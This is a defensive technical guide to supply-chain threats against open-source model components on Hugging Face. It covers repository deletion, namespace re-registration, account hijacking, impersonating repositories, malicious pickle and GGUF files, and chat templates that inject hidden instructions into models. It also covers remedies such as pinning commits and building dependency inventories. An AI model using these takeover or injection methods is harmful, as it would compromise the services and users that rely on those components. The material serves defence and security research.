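# Repository takeover and deletion as supply chain threats to open-source model components

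## How deployed systems fetch model components by name

Open-source AI models usually reach the systems that run them through hubs, which are public websites that host models for download. A program that needs a model contains the model's name, and when the program starts, a software library downloads the files stored under that name on the hub. The team behind the program doesn't have to store and distribute files that often run to many gigabytes, but part of its working system then sits in somebody else's account. The owner of that account can delete the model, change its licence, transfer it to another owner or lose control of it to an attacker. Security researchers count an attack by this route as a supply chain attack because the attacker changes something the victim's system depends on without having to break into the system itself.

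Hugging Face is the largest hub. Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there in a scan on 26 November 2026 (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported over 60,000 models, already fifty times as many as the next largest site of its kind. More than 200,000 companies use the platform, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the company's announcement that it has agreed to buy the hub.

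### Repositories, base models and adapters

A repository is a folder on a hub that holds one model and is versioned with Git, the version-control system most programmers use for source code. It contains the weights (the numbers that training produced), settings that describe the model's architecture, and usually a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. Some repositories also contain Python code. A model card documents the model and normally includes its licence information. Jiang and colleagues compare a model repository to a traditional software package and find that it has everything a package has, plus weights, information about training data and performance figures.

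Most of the 12 practitioners interviewed took a full pretrained model, called the base model, from the hub and trained it further for their own task. Further training can produce a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For each weight matrix W it modifies, a LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA, usually with a scaling factor on the added term. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 stores 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers for it, less than one percent as many. This small size makes an adapter easy to publish and download, but a malicious one can still alter the model's answers to every request.

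A program can fetch each component of a deployed model by name, including the base model, adapter, tokenizer, settings and loading code. The name consists of a namespace, which is the account or organisation that publishes the repository, and the repository's own name, separated by a slash. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) write this pattern as Author/ModelName in *Model Namespace Reuse*. The hub does not allow two accounts to have the same name, so a full name points to only one repository at any given moment. However, the name is not tied to a particular set of files or a particular person, so whoever currently holds the account decides what a program receives when it requests that name.

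### An example: a support-ticket service

An invented company sorts incoming support tickets with a language model. Its service loads the base model `openbase/base-8b` and, on top of it, the adapter `northlake/triage-lora`, which an outside publisher, Northlake, trained for this task. The company runs 20 replicas, identical copies of the service that share the work. Every hour, six new replicas replace older ones that the company's scheduling software has shut down. Each new replica starts with an empty disk and downloads the adapter from the hub without requesting a particular version.

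That makes 144 downloads a day. If the oldest replica is always replaced first, the whole fleet is replaced in 20 / 6 hours, or three hours and 20 minutes. Any change at the hub reaches the service on this schedule, with no action by the company. A hub's download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because a single service of modest size can add thousands of downloads a month.

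### What happens during one load call

The line of code that fetches the adapter looks roughly like `PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "northlake/triage-lora")`, where PEFT is Hugging Face's library for adapters. The quoted name refers to a Git repository. Each saved version of the repository is a commit, which Git labels with a commit hash, a fingerprint computed from the version's content and history. Branches and tags are readable names that point to commits. A branch, such as the default branch `main`, moves to the new commit when the publisher uploads a new version to it. A tag such as `v1.0` marks a milestone and normally stays on the same commit, although Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes functions that let a publisher delete a tag and create it again.

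A commit hash depends on a repository's history as well as its files. When a user duplicates a model repository on the hub, the hub squashes its history into a single commit, as Hugging Face's *Next Steps* explains, so the copy gets a new commit hash even though the files are the same.

The revision is the version a program requests, and it can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. The example service does not specify one, so the load runs as follows.

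1. **The library fills in the missing revision.** With no revision in the call, it takes the latest version of `main`. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* gives this as the default for single files and whole repositories. Other tools follow the same convention, among them the download function in NVIDIA's *utils.hf download utils*.

2. **The hub resolves the name.** The library sends a short request for information about the file. The hub returns the commit hash to which `main` points at that moment, along with the file's size, its download address and an identifier for its content. If the publisher has moved the repository, a redirect forwards the request to the new name, and the load goes on.

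3. **The library checks its cache.** The cache is a folder on the local disk with earlier downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, it has one subfolder per repository, which records the last known commit for each branch and keeps the files of each commit apart. If the current version is already there, the library uses it. Otherwise it downloads the files.

4. **If the hub returns no usable information, the library falls back on the cache.** An older release of the code, in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, treats a lost connection, an outage at the hub and a missing repository alike: it looks for the last copy it downloaded from that branch. Only when it finds none does the call end in an error.

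5. **The library reads the settings and, if the user allows it, runs remote code.** Some models need Python files from their own repository. An entry called `auto_map` in the settings points to those files, and the library executes them if the program has set `trust_remote_code=True`. This happens before the library reads any weights, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) notes in its account of a malicious model.

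6. **The library reads the weights** and applies the adapter to the base model.

Because of the fallback in step 4, a service on a long-lived server with a full cache can keep working for months after the publisher deletes the adapter. A team that relies on failures to learn about problems may not notice the deletion. The example service has no cache to fall back on, because each replica starts with an empty disk.

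Because of the order of steps 5 and 6, a repository can do damage without containing a working model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on 31 malicious repositories that the firm Pluto Security found in the autumn of 2026. The most popular one held no neural network, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. A LoRA adapter rarely needs its own code, so in the example the setting matters mainly for `openbase/base-8b`.

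Step 6 can also run code, depending on the file format. Older weight files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes how a pickle file can execute arbitrary commands when a program opens it, and reports files on Hugging Face that did so. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptive data. Its loader also rejects any file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly, so, as Düzgün points out, there is no room to hide a program at the end. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, lacks that check, and the scan found Windows malware in the unused space.

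Safetensors therefore only prevents code from running when the weights are opened, and the settings stored beside the weights can still carry an attack. Many repositories include a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In the malicious models from the scan, the template added instructions that the user never saw. Düzgün notes that models in the safetensors format have the same kind of template in a separate file.

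### What can happen to the name

Several events can change what the example service receives while its own code stays the same.

| Event | Where `northlake/triage-lora` then leads | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake deletes the repository | Nowhere | New replicas fail to start, and the service gradually stops |
| Northlake deletes its account and a stranger registers the name | To the stranger's files, once a repository of the same name exists | The service fails, then works again with different content |
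| Northlake transfers the repository to a new owner | To the new owner's repository, through a redirect | The service runs on, and changes silently when the new owner uploads a new version |
| An attacker hijacks Northlake's account | To the same repository with the attacker's version on `main` | The service changes silently |
| Northlake changes the licence | To the same repository under different terms | The service runs on, but may breach a legal condition |

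Hugging Face warns publishers that they cannot reverse a deletion. A publisher can also make a repository private, and Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* states that outsiders then get a 404 error, the web's standard reply for a missing page. The error alone does not show whether the repository was deleted or made private. Replicas that are already running keep working because they hold the adapter in memory. The example service loses six replicas an hour and has none left after three hours and 20 minutes, unless its scheduler waits for a healthy replacement before it shuts down an old replica.

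If Northlake deletes only the repository, it keeps its account, and nobody else can publish under its name. If it also deletes the account, every reference to `northlake/triage-lora` in other people's code is orphaned. Saraf and Balassiano found in 2025 that anyone could register a deleted account's name, and demonstrated the takeover on model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. A team whose system fails to start for a day and then starts normally may assume that a minor fault resolved itself. When such an error disappears without anyone on the team fixing it, it deserves investigation.

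Transfers are usually legitimate, as when one company buys another and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face requires rights in both organisations for a move between them, and a direct transfer between individual users needs help from its staff. The redirect then keeps old code working, though it has not always worked consistently. A post in the 2026 forum thread *How to change your username* describes a 2022 case in which an old name still opened in a browser but failed in Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library. According to the same post, Hugging Face's documentation promises redirects for single repositories but not for an organisation that changes its name.

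The risk arises when the old account disappears after the transfer. Saraf and Balassiano explain that a newly registered account with the old name takes precedence over the redirect. The service then switches from the genuine adapter to the stranger's without ever failing to start.

A hijacked account leaves even fewer traces. The attacker needs the publisher's password or an access token with write rights, which is a secret string that lets a program upload files as that account. The attacker's next upload to `main` looks like any other update. In the example, six of the 20 replicas run the attacker's adapter after one hour. If the company spreads tickets evenly, those six handle 30 percent of them, and two identical tickets may be treated differently depending on which replica handles them. Pinning, which means requesting one exact commit hash, would have kept the new version out.

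Hugging Face's download functions take a name, a file, a revision and other technical options, none of which concerns licence terms. A service can therefore start fetching a version whose licence forbids what the service does, and its logs will look the same as before.

### Takeover and impersonation

In a takeover, an attacker gains control of an existing name, through re-registration or account hijacking, and uses it to deliver different files. People who already use the name can receive these files without making any new mistake. In an impersonation, the attacker publishes under a new name that resembles a trusted one, so the attack depends on someone picking the wrong repository.

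In May 2026, an account unrelated to OpenAI impersonated the company's Privacy Filter model with a repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the model card was a nearly verbatim copy of OpenAI's. It differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

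The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The download figure is therefore poor evidence of how many people the malware reached, though it probably helped make the repository look trustworthy. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report.

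OpenAI kept control of its own repository, so a service that already loaded the genuine model by its full name was never exposed. The attack relied on people running a script by hand, outside the load sequence. Carefully checking the publisher's name when choosing the model would have stopped it. That check would not protect against a later takeover, because the name still belongs to the right publisher when the model is chosen.

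### Precedents in ordinary software

Programmers faced both vanished components and reused names long before model hubs existed. Software registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let a program fetch the packages it needs by name. In March 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line package, from npm. Thousands of projects failed to build. Many of their developers had never heard of left-pad, but they used other packages that depended on it. Jiang and colleagues describe model hubs as imitations of these registries, and the hubs inherited the registries' dependence on names.

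GitHub, the largest host of source code, also redirects old repository names. GitHub's *Repository redirects are here* (2013) announced automatic forwarding for renamed repositories, renamed accounts and transferred repositories, covering both web pages and the commands programs use to download code. These redirects have a weakness that model hubs now share. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse a repository's old name, because a new repository under that name disables the redirect. If the old account name is free, a stranger can register it and create that repository, an attack programmers call repository hijacking or repojacking.

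GitHub forwards requests for renamed repositories, except calls to actions, which are reusable steps that run automatically when a project builds or tests its code. If the owner renames a repository that hosts an action, every build that uses the old name fails with the message "repository not found" until the build's owner corrects the name. Hugging Face forwards requests for a moved model even when they come from an unattended automated service.

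## Listing every model component a system depends on

A team can guard against a deleted or re-registered name only if it knows its system uses that name. The support-ticket service's loading code contains two names, `northlake/triage-lora` and `openbase/base-8b`. However, the files in those repositories can point to further repositories, and other parts of the company's code may load models that nobody on the team remembers. An inventory lists all of these components, with the version, owner and licence of each.

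### The dependency tree of an adapter

In the example, the adapter leads to two other repositories:

```
northlake/triage-lora                adapter
├── adapter_model.safetensors        extra weights
└── adapter_config.json              settings
    └── openbase/base-8b             base model (base_model_name_or_path)
        ├── model weights
        ├── tokenizer files
        └── config.json              settings
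            └── openbase/model-code  Python code (auto_map)
```

An adapter's repository can consist of just two files, the settings and the weights, as in an example from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the settings file normally names the base model in the `base_model_name_or_path` field and can give that model's version in the `revision` field. Both sample files in the documentation leave `revision` empty, so the base model is loaded from `main`, the default in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*.

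Whether the base model's name in this file matters depends on how a program loads the adapter. The example service loads the base model itself and passes it to PEFT, so it never uses the name in the adapter's settings. A program can instead call Transformers' `from_pretrained` with just the adapter's name. According to Hugging Face, the function recognises an adapter by its settings file, reads the base model's name there and loads that model first. Whoever controls the adapter's repository then also decides which base model the program loads.

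The field that names the base model can also be missing. PEFT needs only the adapter's type and the layers it modifies, though the documentation recommends naming the base model too. If the name is missing, the team has to find it in the model card or ask the publisher.

The tokenizer is usually stored in the base model's repository. However, a program loads it with a separate call that takes its own name and revision, so the tokenizer can come from a different repository or version than the weights. It therefore needs its own line in the inventory.

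Python code is the easiest dependency to overlook, because the `auto_map` entry can point to a repository other than the model's own. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* gives the format of such a reference as the repository name, two hyphens and the class name. In the example, the base model's `config.json` contains the value `openbase/model-code--modeling_base.BaseModel`. The library then fetches `modeling_base.py` from `openbase/model-code`, a repository whose name appears nowhere in the company's code.

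The example service allows remote code because the base model needs it. For such models, Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises users to request a specific commit. A commit hash for `openbase/base-8b` fixes the settings file, and therefore the name of the code repository, but not the version of the code stored there.

A repository can also contain code outside `auto_map`. Transformers looks for the file `custom_generate/generate.py`, which can replace the library's normal text-generation routine. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes versions of Transformers that copied this file to the local cache before checking whether the user allowed remote code. Those versions still ran the file only with the user's permission, so its presence in a cache does not prove that it ran.

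The inventory also needs to include the versions of the libraries that load the models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a flaw in Transformers 4.56.0 through 5.2.x that a routine download could trigger, without any warning or unsafe setting, on systems that also had the `kernels` package installed. A team that records only its models cannot tell whether such a flaw affects its systems.

### Where names hide in a code base

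The simplest case is a model name written directly inside a loading call. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced how model names travel through the code of 817 GitHub repositories. In code that uses Transformers, the most common pattern with the name inside the call occurred 121 times, and the most common pattern that first stored the name in a variable occurred 115 times. A search that reads only the loading calls would therefore miss many names. Some projects also passed the name through their own functions, so it did not appear where the model was finally loaded.

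Model names are even harder to find in default arguments. In the example company's code, a function begins with `def load_fallback(model="smallbits/base-8b-gguf")` and loads that model unless the calling code names another. Libraries also set default models. In an older README for Transformers, Hugging Face shows the call `pipeline('sentiment-analysis')`, which downloads a model although the programmer has named only a task.

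Names also appear in docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python functions, which often includes example code. A docstring downloads nothing by itself, but a program can if a colleague pastes the example into it. Saraf and Balassiano's search of GitHub projects for names open to takeover shows that these mentions are worth checking. A search limited to `.py` files also misses notebooks, which store their code in `.ipynb` files.

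Some model names never appear in Python code. A container's start script can pass the name to a server program on the command line or in an environment variable. An employee can also deploy a model from a cloud catalogue with a few clicks, and the name then exists only in the settings of the company's cloud account. Nguyen and colleagues mention activepieces, a well-known automation tool whose Hugging Face plugin refers to a flagged model by name. The plugin is written in TypeScript, and the project publishes container images built from that code, so users of the images get the reference without ever seeing it.

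Quantised copies need special attention because third parties often upload them under their own accounts. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits into less memory. `smallbits/base-8b-gguf` sounds like a version of the base model, but the account `smallbits` controls it rather than OpenBase. OpenBase's good reputation does not protect the service if `smallbits` disappears.

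The hub repository can also differ from the project's page on GitHub. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) examined 325 model families with code on GitHub and models on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub reached Hugging Face after 15.82 days on average, and some never did. The study compares the timing of activity on the two sites and does not trace individual fixes, so the delay for a given fix may be longer. An inventory should therefore name the repository the system downloads from.

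### Searching the code and logging the downloads

A static search reads the code without running it. The team first looks for functions that load models, such as `from_pretrained`, `pipeline`, `hf_hub_download` and `snapshot_download`. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compiled 355 combinations of an import statement and a loading call from 26 Python libraries for *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, a large study of model reuse. A company can limit this list to the libraries it uses.

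Next, the team searches files of every type for text that looks like a model name. File paths such as `src/utils` can look like model names, so the team has to check each candidate against the hub. Some old names have no slash. The PEFT documentation still uses `bert-base-uncased` in its sample files, while the Transformers documentation lists the model under `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects added `bert-base-uncased` more often than any other model, so a search only for names with a slash would miss a very common one.

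A plain text search also produces false alarms. Banyongrakkul and colleagues inspected 383 files by hand and found that 73 (19 percent) did not load a model for the project. Some contained the call only in a comment or a demonstration, some used a function of the same name from an unrelated package, and some were copies of other people's packages. Following names through variables and filtering out these cases gave 52 percent fewer false positives than an earlier method and covered 64 percent more files. This search still misses defaults inside libraries and names that a program assembles while it runs.

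The second method is to log what the system downloads. The simplest way is to start with an empty cache, as every new replica in the example does, run every function of the system, and then read the cache folder. Routing all requests to the hub through a proxy server gives a fuller record, including the time of each request and the machine that made it.

For each download, the log should contain both the revision the program requested and the commit it received. A forum answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that Transformers keeps the two separate internally. A log entry with only `main` is of little use after an incident, because `main` may have since moved to a different commit.

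One logging point can cover many frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues found that code for Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other frameworks often ends up calling the same few Hugging Face download functions. However, a log misses anything that did not happen while it was running, such as a monthly job, an emergency fallback or a model copied into the container image at build time.

The team then compares the two lists. In the example, the search finds the adapter and the base model in `serve.py`, and the quantised copy, `smallbits/base-8b-gguf`, in `fallback.py`. One day's log contains the adapter, the base model and `openbase/model-code`. The code repository is missing from the search results because its name appears only in the base model's settings. The quantised copy is missing from the log because the service loads it only when no graphics processor is free.

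| Found by | Likely reason | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Search and log | The system loads the model in normal operation | Enters it in the inventory |
| Search only | Dead code, or a function that has not run | Deletes the reference, or runs the function and enters the model |
| Log only | A library default, a settings file, a start script or a cloud setting | Finds the origin of the name and enters both |

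The team reads the settings files in each listed repository for further names and repeats this until no new ones turn up. Both methods can still miss a component, for instance if a rarely used program builds the component's name from two pieces of text. Blocking the production system from all repositories outside the inventory would reveal such a component, but only when it fails to load.

### Linters and bills of materials

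Bandit, a linter that checks Python source code for known kinds of security mistakes, has a rule for model downloads called *B615*. The rule flags a call that requests no revision. It also flags one that requests only a branch or a tag, because an attacker could move either to malicious files. The call `AutoModel.from_pretrained("org/model-name", revision="v1.0.0")` therefore fails the check even though it looks pinned.

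The rule is easy to run on every code change, so it is a good way to keep out new unpinned calls. reddotrocket's *Silent Injection*, from the developers of a Bandit check for this problem, describes downloads pinned to a commit hash as immune to manipulation by the publisher. Pinning does prevent the publisher from changing the files that are downloaded, but the publisher can still delete the repository. Bandit also reads only Python code, not the start script, the cloud account or the `auto_map` entry, so a clean result does not mean that the inventory is complete.

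A system's dependency tree can continue inside the code that comes with a model. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) ran Bandit on the Python files in model repositories, excluding files that loading a model cannot reach. On Hugging Face, Bandit's rule B615 flagged 3,803 places where a model's own code may download something further without a fixed version. A finding does not prove that the line runs, but a team that allows remote code should search that code for component names just as it searches its own.

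Software vendors increasingly supply a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An AI bill of materials also records a model's origin, training data and dependencies. SPDX 3.0, a standard for such lists, includes one format for it. If every publisher supplied an AI bill of materials, a program could build most of the dependency tree automatically and check it against new security warnings.

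Few publishers yet list every model component a system depends on. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) say that AI bills of materials lack wide adoption and tools, and cite earlier work that found them hard to produce because the necessary information is missing. One reason may be that few people trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. In their survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them, only 27.9 percent of the publishers and 31.4 percent of the users did so. When choosing a model, 25 percent of the users rated knowing its base model as critical, and 12.5 percent rated having a known organisation behind it as critical.

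These percentages are rough. The researchers emailed invitations to almost 700 publishers and more than 1,800 users, and about one in 14 publishers and one in 19 users answered. People who care about documentation may have been more willing to reply, so the true shares could be even lower. For now, a team has to write its own inventory. A spreadsheet is enough to start, but a standard format makes later automatic checks easier.

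### How projects add and replace models

An inventory goes out of date as projects add models. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects. Developers changed the set of models in 14.4 percent of the pairs and the set of software libraries in 38.1 percent. Of the 1,426 model changes, 88.6 percent were additions and 8.3 percent were removals. Where the number of models grew, the median project line ended with twice as many as it started with. Many of the additions were for testing, not for the product. Of the 328 changes for which developers gave a reason, 107 related to missing tests or evaluations.

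Models appear to change less often than libraries partly because of how the study counts changes. It counts a new version of a library as a change, and such updates make up 38.9 percent of all library changes. For models it tracks only the name, so it doesn't count new weights published under the same name. Still, the gap remains for additions alone. Among projects that added any, the median project added a model every 3.75 releases and a library every two.

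Release notes and commit messages are a poor substitute for an inventory. Developers documented 37.9 percent of the model changes in the study and only 16.8 percent of the removals. The study sampled active, public Python projects with regular, well-numbered releases, which probably keep better records than most. It does not consider revisions, so it does not show how many projects pin their models.

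Many projects appear to use several models, which makes the risk harder to manage than if each used one famous model. In *Generate with CodeXHug*, Palombo, Di Sipio and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for the names of popular Hugging Face models and found them in 71,748 repositories, of which 43.7 percent named more than one. A few repositories named over 100, but these were mostly tools for downloading and testing models. The list of models dates from June 2024 and includes only the most downloaded, so an obscure adapter like `northlake/triage-lora` would not appear in it. The true share of projects that use several models is therefore probably higher, unless many of the matching repositories only mention a model without using it.

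### How far flagged models and remote code spread

Nguyen and colleagues also searched GitHub and Hugging Face for mentions of 16,977 models that a scanner had flagged as unsafe. The models came from a database run by Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses. Of these, 3,757 (22.1 percent) were mentioned in at least one GitHub project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. On Hugging Face, 1,239 Spaces, which are small web applications hosted on the site, also referred to flagged models.

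Developers had used 136 of the flagged models as the base for 419 further models, and the scanner had flagged 43 of those as well. One popular sentiment classifier, flagged because its pickle file could run code, had 24 derived models, only four of which had switched to the safetensors format. Users of the other 20 do not automatically see a warning posted on the original model's page, so they need to know which model theirs was derived from to learn that the warning may apply to them.

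The figures measure exposure, not harm. The most frequently mentioned model in the study is a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself. A name in a code file does not prove that the program ever loads the model, and scanners make mistakes. But the search also missed names that programs assemble at run time, and it could link a derived model to its base only where the publisher had declared the link. None of the recurring code patterns the researchers extracted checks a model's hash or origin before loading it.

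Remote code is rarer. Siddiq and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 percent. The share was 3.2 percent on OpenCSG and 4.65 percent on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. They identified these repositories by a tag or by typical file names, so some may contain code that a user does not need.

The low share of repositories with custom code does not show that such models are rarely used, because the study counts an abandoned experiment and a model with millions of downloads equally. Its example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models. About 64 percent of the repositories with custom code on Hugging Face were for text generation, the kind of model that the example service uses. The low overall share still suggests that most teams could forbid remote code by default and treat each model that needs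 it as an exception.

### The inventory for the support-ticket service

The team started with two names, and the finished list has five lines. The revision column shows the revision the service requests, with the commit it last received in brackets. The publisher of the quantised copy states no licence, which the team would not have noticed without filling in the licence column.

| Component | Name | Revision | Owner | Licence | File format | Where loaded |
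|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | `northlake/triage-lora` | `main` (`7c1e9ab`) | Northlake | Apache 2.0 | safetensors | `serve.py`, at start |
| Base model | `openbase/base-8b` | `main` (`e04d512`) | OpenBase | OpenBase's own licence | safetensors | `serve.py`, at start |
| Tokenizer | `openbase/base-8b` | `main` (`e04d512`) | OpenBase | OpenBase's own licence | JSON | `serve.py`, at start |
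| Loading code | `openbase/model-code` | `main` (`19fb3c8`) | OpenBase | Apache 2.0 | Python | Through `auto_map` in the base model's settings |
| Fallback model | `smallbits/base-8b-gguf` | `main` (not yet loaded) | `smallbits`, identity unknown | None stated | GGUF | `fallback.py`, default argument |

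## Checking whether a model's name can be taken over

The finished inventory contains four repositories under three accounts: `northlake`, `openbase` and `smallbits`. The team now needs to check whether a stranger could register each account's name. This can happen after a publisher deletes its account, whether or not it first moved its models elsewhere. Security researchers call this kind of takeover namespace reuse. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on the hub, not a stolen password.

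### When a publisher deletes its account

If Northlake deletes its account, its adapter disappears too, and requests for `northlake/triage-lora` return the status code 404 ("not found") instead of 200 ("success"). Saraf and Balassiano showed that a stranger can then register `northlake`. Once the stranger creates a repository called `triage-lora`, requests return 200 again.

The only warning is the error from loading the model between the deletion and the takeover. The example service starts six replicas an hour, so it would run into this error within minutes. A monthly job might not run until after the takeover. If the stranger takes the name a week after the deletion, the chance that the job runs during that week is about 7 in 30.

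A long-running server can also fail to detect that the original repository is missing, because its library may load the cached copy until a stranger's repository appears under the same name and then download the new version.

### When a publisher moves its models first

In the second route, a larger company, here called Lakeworks, buys Northlake and transfers the adapter to its own account. The hub now answers requests for the old name with status code 307, a redirect to the new address. Hugging Face's redirects cover its website, programming interfaces and the common libraries, so the service loads `lakeworks/triage-lora` even though its code still contains the old name. Some months later, a Lakeworks administrator deletes the empty Northlake account. The redirect still works, but anyone can now register the name `northlake`. When a stranger registers it and creates a new `triage-lora`,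 the hub delivers that repository instead of following the redirect.

SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that the attack may draw less suspicion because it causes no downtime. Other signs are just as weak. Before the takeover, the old link redirects an employee who opens it in a browser to the genuine adapter's page. Afterwards, the link returns status code 200 instead of 307, which looks like normal operation. Lakeworks also has little reason to notice, because nobody has touched its repository.

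Renaming an account can have the same effect as moving all its models to another account and deleting the original. Renaming a single repository does not let a stranger take over its old name, because only people with rights in the account can create a repository under that name.

### Reading the status codes

To tell whether a model's name is free, the team has to check both the code for the model and whether the account named before the slash still exists.

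| Situation | Code for `northlake/triage-lora` | Account `northlake` | Can a stranger take the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 200 | Exists | No |
| Northlake deleted the repository or made it private | 404 | Exists | No |
| Northlake deleted its account | 404 | Missing | Yes |
| Northlake moved the adapter and kept its account | 307 | Exists | Not while the account exists |
| Northlake moved the adapter and deleted its account | 307 | Missing | Yes |
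| A stranger has taken the name | 200 | Exists | Already happened |

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, give the codes and signs for the two situations marked "Yes". A missing account's name may be unavailable, since Hugging Face blocks some old names from registration. A team checking a model cannot see which names are blocked, so it should treat every missing account as open to takeover.

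The first and last rows look identical, so the check can find a name that someone could take, but not one that someone has already taken. To look for a completed takeover, the team can check whether the repository still contains the commit recorded in its inventory. If `7c1e9ab` no longer exists in `northlake/triage-lora`, someone has replaced or rewritten the repository's history. Finding the commit does not rule out a takeover, because an attacker who kept a full copy of the old repository can upload its history unchanged and add a malicious version on top. A program pinned to the old commit would then receive the genuine files, while an unpinned one would get the attacker's.

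### The check applied to the support-ticket service

The team writes a short script that requests the four model pages and the three account pages. The team turns off automatic redirects so that the script reports a 307 when a page has moved, instead of only the 200 from the new page.

Three repositories, `northlake/triage-lora`, `openbase/base-8b` and `openbase/model-code`, return 200, and the accounts `northlake` and `openbase` both exist. The fourth, `smallbits/base-8b-gguf`, returns 307 and redirects to `bitpress/base-8b-gguf`. The account `smallbits` no longer exists. The colleague who filled in the inventory had opened the old name in a browser, did not notice the redirect, and recorded `smallbits` as the owner.

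Because the service loads this model only as a fallback, a takeover could have gone unnoticed for a long time. The team changes the name in `fallback.py` to `bitpress/base-8b-gguf` and corrects the owner in the inventory. A takeover of the old name can then no longer affect the service, although the team still knows nothing about `bitpress`.

An orphaned name is harder to fix when it is in a file that someone else controls. The reference to `openbase/model-code` is in the base model's settings file, which OpenBase controls. If that name became free, the team could ask OpenBase to correct the reference, but until OpenBase did so, the team would have to load the model from its own copy with a corrected settings file.

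### Legit Security's study of renamed accounts

Legit Security, a company that sells tools for securing software development, described the redirect weakness in 2023 and called it AIJacking. Its researchers first tried it on their own account. They renamed `high-rep-account` to `new-high-rep-account`, saw the hub forward requests to the new name, and found that the old name was available to register.

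Finding real cases was harder because Hugging Face had no public archive of past repository names. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages. They picked several dates, extracted the model names from the archived listings and requested each model from the live site. If a request was redirected, they checked whether the account had changed its name. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive had saved only some of the pages.

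The most prominent case was `sberbank-ai`, the former name of the `ai-forever` account. The researchers took over the old name. The models under the new name had more than 250,000 downloads in total. When the researchers reported the problem, Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular namespaces. That mechanism had missed `sberbank-ai`, so Hugging Face added the name to its blocklist by hand.

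According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Hugging Face told the researchers that it automatically retired the old names of only the most popular models and datasets. The rest had to be handled manually, and Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that manual work could keep up. Hugging Face declined to comment to The Information.

Caspi also said that attackers could have quickly corrupted hundreds of thousands of apps that relied on these models. The download count does not support a number that large. A hundred services like the one in the example, each downloading 144 times a day, would reach 250,000 downloads in a little over 17 days. Anyone who had switched to the name `ai-forever` was also safe from this attack. The case does show that Hugging Face's automatic protection failed to cover some fairly popular models.

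### Orphaned names in cloud catalogues

Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano looked for abandoned names in the model catalogues of large cloud providers. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed there. The researchers found several models with this mark whose publishers no longer had Hugging Face accounts.

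The researchers registered one of the missing accounts and created a model with the old name. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the catalogue fetched their version, which gave them access to the endpoint, the environment where the model ran. Google had confined that environment to a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of its cloud.

The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI applications. The researchers obtained the endpoint's permissions, which an attacker could use as an initial entry point into a customer's Azure environment. They removed the harmful part of each model after the test.

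A customer who picks a model from such a catalogue may never visit Hugging Face and has little reason to wonder who owns the account there. The check mark may reassure the customer, although it only concerned whether the model would run. The example company needs to check any model that an employee deployed from a cloud catalogue in the same way as a model name in its code.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publisher has disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This blocks models whose publisher names have been free for weeks or months, but it can miss a takeover if a publisher deletes an account and a stranger re-registers the name before the next scan. A scan that looks only for missing accounts would also miss any name that somebody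 had re-registered before the scans began.

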